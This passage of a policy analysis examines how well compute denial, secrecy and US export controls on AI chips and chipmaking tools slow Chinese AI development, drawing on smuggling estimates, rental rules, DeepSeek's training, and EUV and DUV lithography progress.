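R = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r)

where K is compute, L is the work of researchers and r sets how well one replaces the other. The table uses two invented values of r and starts from an output of 1.

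| Change | Good substitutes (r = 0.5) | Poor substitutes (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the researchers, same compute | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Same researchers, a tenth of the compute | 0.43 | 0.18 |

If hardware denial left a rival with a tenth of its compute, the rival would do either 43% or 18% as much research as before.

The companies' budgets are some evidence that compute is hard to replace, because the companies could hire more people with the money they spend on experiments but mostly buy compute instead. They may do so because good researchers are scarce, or because investors have given them more money than they can use carefully. Barnett adds that a shortage of compute might push researchers towards ideas that suit small budgets. That would help a rival keep working, though perhaps on less valuable ideas.

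Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Scher argues that such a halt would have to restrict research as well as chips, so he has a reason to stress how much people can do with a few chips. But he is right that nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

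As AI does more of the research, staff and compute will become harder to tell apart. A company that wants ten times as many researchers may be able to run ten times as many agents, but only if it has the chips. A country short of chips could then find it harder than it does now to make up for the shortage with many clever people.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% every quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

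Costs fall fastest when a capability is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profits rather than from the model becoming cheaper to run.

Other measurements give very different rates of price decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found an annual fall of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the posted prices of 3,208 models for quality and found that they fell by only about half in a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models write so much more text for each answer. Zhu's figures better reflect what ordinary customers pay, but Roodman and Bye's are more relevant to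 a government trying to withhold a capability, because a rival needs only the cheapest model that can do the job.

Training costs fall too. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability, whereas Gundlach and colleagues put the gain before 2023 at 2.1-fold a year. Suppose a rival would need k times as much compute as it has to reach some capability with its present methods. If better methods reduce the requirement by a factor of g each year and the rival never gets another chip, it will reach the capability after

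t = log(k) / log(g) years

| Shortage of compute | Methods improve 2.1-fold a year | Methods improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 37 months | 15 months |
| 100 times | 74 months | 31 months |

Even a hundredfold shortage only delays the rival. The delay will be shorter if the rival can buy or make more chips, and longer if the best methods work poorly at small scale. Secrecy also lengthens it. If secrecy halved the rival's yearly gain from sixfold to threefold, a tenfold shortage would last 25 months instead of 15. Denying know-how and denying hardware therefore reinforce each other, but neither can keep a fixed capability from a patient rival forever. A centrifuge good enough to enrich uranium for a bomb is an example of a fixed capability.

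Some capabilities will also become available on chips that nobody controls. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

### What a continuing lead in compute is worth

A lead can last even though any given level of capability gets cheaper to reach, because the leader benefits from the same improvements. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. A bigger computer therefore doesn't help someone who only wants to beat people, but it still helps against another computer.

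The length of the lead depends on how fast the leader's effective compute grows. Training budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. If better methods multiply that by six, effective compute grows about 25-fold a year, and a rival with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute is nearly nine months behind. That is close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average, though the match could be a coincidence. The gap stays the same as long as the rival's compute grows as fast as the leader's. If the rival's compute only doubles each year, the gap widens by almost three months a year.

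Fogelson and colleagues' equations suggest that extra compute improves a model rather slowly. By one well-known scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. On that basis, the model of a leader with ten times the compute would make about 30% fewer errors and could complete tasks about 40% longer with the same chance of success. These are rough theoretical figures that assume each step of a task succeeds or fails independently.

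The same tenfold lead in chips lets a country run ten times as many copies of a given model. One copy may be enough to help somebody make a pathogen, so the extra chips matter little there. They matter far more for research, or for finding and fixing flaws in a whole country's software, where more agents can do more work. A rival that steals the leader's weights would have an equally good model but could run only a tenth as many copies. Since 2022 about 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so the real gap is not much smaller than tenfold.

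## Results of the controls on AI chips since 2022

American export controls account for some of that gap, though nobody knows how much. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China, which is the closest thing yet to a real-world test of hardware denial in AI. The test has been messy because Washington changed the rules almost every year, enforced them loosely and, until November 2026, let Chinese companies rent abroad the chips they could not buy.

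### The rules and their reversals

The Biden administration introduced the controls in October 2022 and expanded them in October 2023 and December 2024, according to ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. Exporters need a licence to sell China any chip above certain performance levels. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, first the H800 and then, after the 2023 rules restricted it, the H20. Epoch AI cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them weakened designs.

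The Trump administration reversed course several times in 2025. In April it required a licence for the H20. In May it said it would not enforce a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued in January. In July it allowed H20 sales again, which former officials from Trump's first term called "a strategic misstep", according to Phenomenal World (2025). China itself then restricted imports of the H20.

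In December 2025 the administration also allowed sales of the stronger H200. The Cipher Brief describes these as conditional sales to approved customers, with revenue sharing. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's previous generation, but the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) pointed out that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on that generation. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

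Renting chips was a much bigger gap in the rules. In August 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on shipments.

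The rule sets its threshold in "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. According to the law firm summary Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units. That is

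12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

A limit of 760 H100s would prevent a large training run but would block little research, since by Barnett's count eight H100s were enough for about half the innovations he studied.

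### How much compute Chinese companies have

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling. That figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips. *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* ("46% of China's AI compute depends on Nvidia chips; heavy blow expected from controls") (정, 2026) reports an October 2026 estimate by IFP that Chinese AI companies rented about 24% of their compute abroad and got another 22% from smuggled chips.

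Researchers usually state such totals in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. IFP expected China to have 4.6 million by the end of 2026, with rented and smuggled chips each supplying about a million. Before the November rule, it expected 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with rented compute growing to 2.8 million. Renting would have supplied more than two fifths of that growth, so the new rule could hurt Chinese companies more than several of the earlier ones did.

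Estimates of China's total compute are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates from demand that the country has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The analyst's colleague, working from the supply of chips, got nearly the same number before the two compared notes. The analyst admits that both estimates could, by chance, be wrong in the same direction.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It examines both supply and sales, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supplier and reach a buyer in China.

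| Evidence | Central estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that left legitimate suppliers | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of all the compute inside China at the time. The estimate has a wide range, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Known allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the trade, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

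Trade statistics suggest that AI servers are reaching China through other countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Part of that difference arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them. But servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers.

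Some cases suggest that sellers did not check their customers carefully. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers from the American maker Supermicro. Running them would have required over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total. American prosecutors have charged a Supermicro co-founder with smuggling. Chinese financial filings indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, also traced restricted chips to Chinese universities.

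The number of smuggled AI chips seems large by Chinese standards but small by American ones. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in two years and compares this to one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, shows how renting and smuggling can overlap. According to Grunewald, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal as long as Megaspeed was not itself Chinese. Alibaba had reportedly lent it money, and reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

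In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the American government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told officials they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all the chips in other warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

The Megaspeed case became a scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang admitted to a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. He resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, but the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Hours after his return, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which in effect bars them from buying advanced American chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Bot Mutiny's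 *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the government cited only a risk of diversion, not any actual case.

The claim that Megaspeed smuggled chips remains unproven, and the government's delay in acting is better evidence about the controls. According to press reports that Rhodium Group summarises, the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials, and delayed listing the company for months although the Treasury secretary wanted it listed. CoCom had similar trouble during the Cold War, when governments that were supposed to police exports also wanted the sales.

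### What DeepSeek trained on

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that succeeded without enough chips. It trained V3, the base for R1, on H800s. Gregory Allen, who testified to Congress about the company, explains the widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million. DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. This covers only the final run, not the hundreds of experiments before it.

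Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules by slowing the links between chips, but kept most of the computing speed that matters for training. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites DeepSeek's use of H800s as proof that better algorithms can overcome hardware limits. Because these limits were fairly mild, DeepSeek's success is little evidence of what a skilled team could do under strict controls.

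It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, released in April 2026. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says that the company still used Nvidia chips, and an unnamed senior American official said that these were Nvidia's most advanced. AI Proem's *Part 2* notes that DeepSeek did not disclose what it used, and that Huawei says the smaller V4-Flash was partly trained on Huawei chips. Huawei's chips can run V4, which is easier than training it.

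DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. According to Analytics Drift, the company later linked its prices to the chip shortage, expecting to charge less for V4-Pro once Huawei made more of its newest chips.

### Evidence for and against a slowdown

The clearest effect of the controls is that Chinese companies pay more for compute. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the maker's price. A Chinese company that relies on them therefore gets perhaps half to two thirds as much compute for its money as an American one. This estimate excludes the risk of buying servers without a warranty from an unknown seller.

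Chinese developers also still depend on the chips that Washington wants to deny them. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) counts only two models developed entirely in China that were trained with Chinese chips. Companies would hardly take such trouble to get Nvidia's chips if domestic ones were good substitutes.

The November 2026 rule may give better evidence, because it cut off a large supply at once. Reuters reported within days that Zhipu was struggling to develop its next model, GLM-5.5. Moonshot expects the time between its main releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to rented compute. Both companies want the rule removed, so they have some reason to exaggerate its effects.

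Chinese models kept up, which is evidence against a slowdown. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored nearly as high as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2026, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues judged in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that the United States and its partners were dominant in chips and cloud computing but only level with China in AI models. If the controls had worked well, that dominance should have produced a lead in models too.

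Kimi K3 is questionable evidence for the view that chips matter little. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using more of them remotely in Thailand. If that is true, the controls leaked, and we cannot infer from the model what Moonshot could have made without those chips.

Nobody can directly measure how much of the gap in compute between China and the United States the controls caused, because there is no way to observe a China that could buy chips freely. Several other causes would have produced a gap even without the controls. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even in an open market. Beijing also kept out H20 chips that Washington was willing to let China buy.

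Timing also makes the effect of the controls hard to measure. IFP notes that developers have kept training frontier models on a generation of chips for roughly four years, so an H800 bought legally in 2023 could still be useful in 2027. A control introduced in 2022 may only now be having its full effect. The newest controls also came into force just as American companies were making their models harder to distil. Parekh expects these measures together to extend the American lead to nine months, from between three and six, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also puts the possible lag at up to nine months. If the lead does grow, it will be hard to say how much of the increase the chip controls caused.

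CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* suggests judging the controls by the gap in compute between the United States and China, because the controls are half of a strategy that also involves building more compute in the United States. The gap is easier to measure than the quality of models, but it also widens when American companies spend more on compute, which they would probably have done without the controls.

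### Rhodium Group's scenarios

In December 2026, Rhodium Group estimated how two American policies would change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms, including rented compute.

Under strict enforcement, the American government restricts chip rental, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200s. This raises the gap in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. Under a "transactional" policy, Chinese companies may rent chips through large American cloud providers, and the gap peaks at sevenfold in 2027. By 2030 the gap depends as much on Chinese chip production as on American policy.

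| Gap in 2030 | China struggles to make more chips | China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

IFP's figures make the doubling in 2027 look plausible, if a little optimistic. If Chinese companies lost both their rented and their smuggled compute, 46% of the total, a sixfold gap would become

6 / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 11

Officials can end a rental contract, but they cannot retrieve chips already in China. If China lost only the rented share, which IFP forecast at about 32% for the end of 2027, the gap would widen to roughly ninefold. The rest of the increase would have to come from stopping new smuggling and new H200 sales.

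Strict enforcement also needs people. According to 정, the United States had eight export control officers abroad in 2025 and planned to have 20 by the end of 2026 and 65 by the end of 2027, if Congress funds them. Sellers have already reacted. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Nanos and colleagues report that banks there have paused loans for related projects. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

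### Comparing a lead in ideas with a lead in chips

These estimates let us compare the effects of denying a rival algorithms and denying it compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a lead of t years in algorithms is equivalent to having 3ᵗ times as much compute, and having k times as much compute is equivalent to a lead of log(k) / log(3) years in algorithms.

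| Advantage | Equivalent factor in compute | Equivalent years of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas 2.5 months ahead (Buck's estimate of the insider's lead) | 1.26 | 0.2 |
| Ideas 4 months ahead (the open-weight lag of spring 2026) | 1.44 | 0.3 |
| Sixfold lead in chips | 6 | 1.6 |
| Twelvefold lead in chips | 12 | 2.3 |

On these figures, the lead in chips is worth far more than the lead in algorithms, and this result does not depend much on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a four-month lead in algorithms is equivalent to a 1.8-fold lead in chips, while a sixfold lead in chips is equivalent to a year of algorithmic progress.

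A government choosing between tighter chip controls and more secrecy should compare how much each would add. Increasing the gap in chips from sixfold to twelvefold is equivalent to about seven and a half months of algorithmic progress. To gain as much from secrecy, American companies would have to extend their lead in ideas from four months to almost a year. That seems unlikely while rivals are working on the same problems and can learn a good deal from each new product.

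The years in the table do not measure how far behind a rival is, because the rival's stock of chips also grows. Training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows about 12-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a sixth of the leader's compute would be between eight and nine months behind, and one with a twelfth would be about a year behind. Doubling the gap in compute therefore adds a little over three months to the lag.

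The comparison leaves out three things. The first, which could reverse it, is that the yearly tripling is an average over many small improvements and a few large ones. Gundlach and colleagues cite a tenfold gain from reasoning models, which equals about 2.1 years of progress at the average rate. A company would have a larger advantage than a sixfold lead in chips for as long as it kept a discovery of that size secret.

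The table also doesn't account for scale. If most algorithmic gains grow with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a rival loses less from missing new ideas and more from lacking chips than the table implies, and both effects favour denying hardware.

The gap between countries is also not the gap between projects. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI companies use only a minority of the world's AI compute. Suppose the largest American project uses a tenth of American compute, and China puts three tenths of its own into a single project. A sixfold national gap then shrinks to

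6 × 0.1 / 0.3 = 2

China may find it difficult to concentrate its AI chips in large data centres, since many are scattered among small buyers or are in other countries. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Huang and others who oppose tighter controls argue that denying China chips pushes it to make its own. There is good evidence that the controls changed what Chinese companies buy. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper, after official exports of Nvidia's chips paused. DeepSeek gave Huawei's engineers, but not Nvidia's, early access to its V4 model so that they could prepare their software. Chow and Chen report that Huawei's newest chips could run the model within hours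 of its release. Software written for Huawei's chips is a lasting gain for the company because it makes it easier for customers to stay.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that the controls may also have encouraged Chinese companies to release open-weight models, which others can adapt and run on whatever hardware they have. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty chip companies in which those affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But research spending and patents are weak measures of success. A company that has lost its supplier or its customers may spend more on research and still be worse off.

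The opposing argument is that Beijing would support its own chipmakers in any case. IFP expects the Chinese government to create demand for Huawei's chips by keeping American ones out of important industries, even if Washington allows their sale. China restricted the H20 just after the United States had lifted its own restrictions on the chip, which fits that prediction well.

Extra demand helps Huawei only if it can make more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even if Huawei made four million AI chips in 2027, five times a very generous estimate for 2025, its output measured by computing power would fall from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's. Controls on chips have probably given Huawei more customers than it can supply, and its progress over the next few years depends more on the separate controls on chipmaking machines.

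## Results of the controls on chipmaking tools and skills

Huawei cannot make enough AI chips because Chinese factories lack the best chipmaking machines and some of the skill to use the machines they have. Chipmaking is more like bomb-building than any other work behind AI, and newcomers to bomb-building needed years of practice even when they had complete drawings. If tacit knowledge slows a capable rival anywhere in AI, it should do so in chipmaking.

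### How factories make an advanced chip

A factory starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. It coats the wafer with a film of material and then with photoresist, a liquid that changes when light hits it. A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer onto the resist. Workers wash away part of the resist, etch the film underneath and clean off the remaining resist. They repeat this for dozens of layers, which takes hundreds of steps and often about three months. Then they cut the wafer into chips and test them. They package an AI chip beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that feeds it data.

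The finest detail that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

d = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k is about 0.3 in good factories. TrendForce (2025) gives wavelengths of 193 nanometres (nm) for the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and 13.5 nm for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) ones. "Immersion" DUV machines put water under the lens, which raises NA to 1.35, so d is about 43 nm. A standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33, and d is about 12 nm.

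A factory with only DUV machines can print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. This works down to the "7 nm" generation of chips (the number no longer matches any measurement on the chip, but a smaller number means a denser chip). Each extra exposure adds steps that can go wrong.

### Why only one company makes EUV machines

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so EUV machines have to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes lasers that hit molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into a 200,000°C plasma that gives off the light. Each mirror takes months to make. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of these machines, built a working prototype in 2001, but factories did not sell chips made with its machines until 2019. One machine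 costs about $250 million.

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) explains how ASML brought EUV machines to commercial production. Its future customers TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in it, and TSMC's engineers worked so closely with ASML's that a TSMC director called them "one team". ASML bought the company that made its light source and a 24.9% stake in the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its mirrors. Its contracts stop core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also tried to develop EUV machines but never reached commercial production. A competitor today would need to replace many of ASML's 5,100 suppliers.

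### Why good machines can still give poor yields

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. In the simplest model, flaws land at random and one flaw ruins a chip, so

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of flaws per square centimetre.

| Flaws per cm² | Yield of a phone chip (1 cm²) | Yield of a large AI chip (8 cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% |

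A factory that makes phone chips profitably could therefore ruin most of its AI chips. Designers reduce these losses by adding spare circuits and switching off faulty ones.

Engineers reduce D by tracing each kind of flaw to the step that caused it, which takes many wafers and much experience. A factory can own the right machine and still be unable to tell whether that machine or a later etching step is at fault. MacKenzie and Spinardi found similar judgement in the workers who watched for a metal surface to turn hazy. Chipmakers write down much of their own judgement as machine settings. That part is explicit knowledge that a thief could copy, though settings tuned for one factory may not work in another.

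### Flynn's case for controlling tools

*Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020), published before most of today's controls existed, argued that chipmaking equipment was a much better target than AI software or algorithms. The paper, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), opposes controls on general-purpose software and untrained algorithms because companies publish them on purpose and would not try to stop copying. It also argues that controls would drive away foreign researchers and damage the government's relations with AI companies.

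Chipmaking equipment looked like a more promising target for controls because few companies could make it. American firms had 47% of the market, Japanese firms 30% and Dutch firms 17%. The machines were too large and rare to smuggle easily, and existing controls on the best machines had not led China to make good substitutes.

Flynn also warned against controlling chips without first controlling the tools. By his account, when the United States stopped Intel from supplying the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer, China used its own processors and soon had the fastest supercomputer in the world. The Chinese chips may have been made with imported equipment.

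Washington partly followed this order. It persuaded the Dutch government to block an EUV sale to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in 2019, then imposed controls on AI chips and many more tools at the same time in October 2022. Flynn's view of software has held up less well. He described trained AI systems as tools that each did one job, and assumed that researchers would go on publishing general methods. Companies now sell general-purpose models and keep many of their methods secret, so there is more to guard than in 2020. His view of tools has to be judged by what China has built since.

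### The limits on American help

Before October 2022, American engineers could legally help Chinese factories make advanced chips. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that toolmakers helped plan factories, installed and repaired machines, and trained staff to get the most out of them. According to its industry sources, some also developed advanced manufacturing processes for Chinese customers under contract. The Bucy report had most strongly recommended restricting this kind of active teaching.

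The October 2022 rule from BIS (2022), the Commerce Department bureau that writes export rules, required "U.S. persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain advanced chips in China. EMSNow's *Pillsbury Law Group Analysis of Recent U.S. Commerce China-Related Export Controls* notes that the rule applies to American citizens wherever they are. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2022) lists shipping, arranging shipments and servicing among the covered activities, even for equipment that American export law does not otherwise cover. The rule therefore still applied to an American engineer who repaired a foreign machine.

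The limits on Americans helping Chinese chip factories are meant to deny China tacit knowledge. They are easier to enforce than a ban on an idea because officials can identify the people and the factories. But they do not apply to Taiwanese or Dutch engineers, and as of November 2024 Americans could still help Chinese factories make older kinds of chip. Staff at those factories learn skills that may carry over to newer kinds.

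Nobody has isolated the rule's effect. CSIS found that research spending by eight Chinese toolmakers grew somewhat more slowly after 2021. This could be because they lost foreign help, or because Chinese factories rushed to stockpile foreign machines and needed fewer domestic ones. The government introduced the limits on people, parts and machines at the same time, so, as in the nuclear studies, the effect of denying know-how can't be separated from the effect of denying equipment.

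### Engineers who changed sides

Liang Mong Song worked for TSMC and then Samsung before becoming SMIC's co-chief executive. According to Low and colleagues, he and the engineers who came with him made SMIC a company of global importance. SMIC already had factories and imported machines, so its case suggests that experienced people can greatly help a company that has the equipment.

China has tried to repeat this in lithography. Reuters found that a recruitment drive begun in 2019 offered chip experts signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. It especially sought recently retired, Chinese-born ASML staff. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and found former colleagues working under aliases. Another, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light source technology, and his team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

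ASML can do little to stop former staff from taking their know-how to China. European privacy law limits how far it can track them, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce in China. In 2019 ASML was awarded $845 million against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with state support.

### The Shenzhen prototype

The recruits' main result is an EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that the team finished the machine in early 2025 and that it produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. They said copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without the company's former engineers. Britain's first bomb designers had also worked on an earlier bomb, but they too found large gaps in their knowledge.

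The team built the prototype partly from old ASML machines and parts bought second-hand through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk, which looks like an attempt to turn explicit knowledge into practised skill. The machine fills almost a whole factory floor. Its worst weakness is its optics, because the team cannot get mirrors as good as Zeiss's. Huawei also keeps its chip teams apart for secrecy, a practice that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found slowed covert weapons programmes.

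The machine had still produced no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source, with a claimed 90% of its parts made in China. Its output was 15 watts, compared with about 250 watts for ASML's light sources when chipmakers began using them in volume. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the Langdao Silex source three to five years from mass production. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China will have a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

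The forecasts differ partly because they refer to different achievements.

| Forecast | Achievement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government's goal, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Low and colleagues' starting estimate | Large-scale commercial production with EUV | 2037–2039 |

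Low and colleagues get their dates by starting from the 2025 prototype and adding the 12 to 14 years that ASML needed after a comparable stage. One company's history is thin evidence. China could move faster because it knows which approach worked and need not repeat the experiments with xenon that ASML ran before settling on tin. It also has state money, stolen secrets and AI systems to help with software and design. But its suppliers are much weaker. Chinese companies have less than 1% of even their home market for the photoresists that DUV machines use. The late 2030s seems a reasonable guess with a wide margin of error, and a few working chips in 2030 would not be strong evidence against it.

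### Older lithography machines

China is closer to replacing the DUV machines it already depends on. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that a Shanghai company, Aishengna, has delivered its first five immersion machines to factories for testing. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) describes this as the start of mass production, but output is only five machines a year, against ASML's 130. The machines are for 28 nm chips, several generations behind those used for AI. Low and colleagues expect domestic machines good enough for 7 nm production around 2035.

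Some of the Chinese-made machines also contain foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese DUV machine, which SMIC and Huawei are testing, contains Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

These tests may matter more than the number of machines. Chinese factories used to avoid domestic lithography tools because ASML machines gave better yields and a bad tool could spoil expensive wafers. Without use in real production, the toolmakers could not find and fix their machines' faults. Export controls give factories a reason to put up with poor tools, which gives Chinese toolmakers the practice they lacked. Montgomery similarly suggested that foreign help to nuclear programmes can stop local staff from learning.

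Despite the controls, China has access to foreign DUV machines. It imported about 180 between 2021 and 2024 and can still buy some immersion models. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would stop sales of those models. The Dutch have a commercial reason to resist, because China accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026.

### What Chinese factories produce

SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips on ASML's DUV machines. Low and colleagues put SMIC's most advanced generation at 7 nm. TSMC began producing 7 nm chips in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* points out that SMIC has spaced one part of its transistors more tightly than Intel does in its newest process, but that this costs far more than it would with EUV. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC is expanding its Beijing plants for 7 nm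 and 14 nm chips.

Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, double the share a year earlier. If that is right, SMIC was learning quickly without EUV machines or American engineers, though more than half of those chips were still defective.

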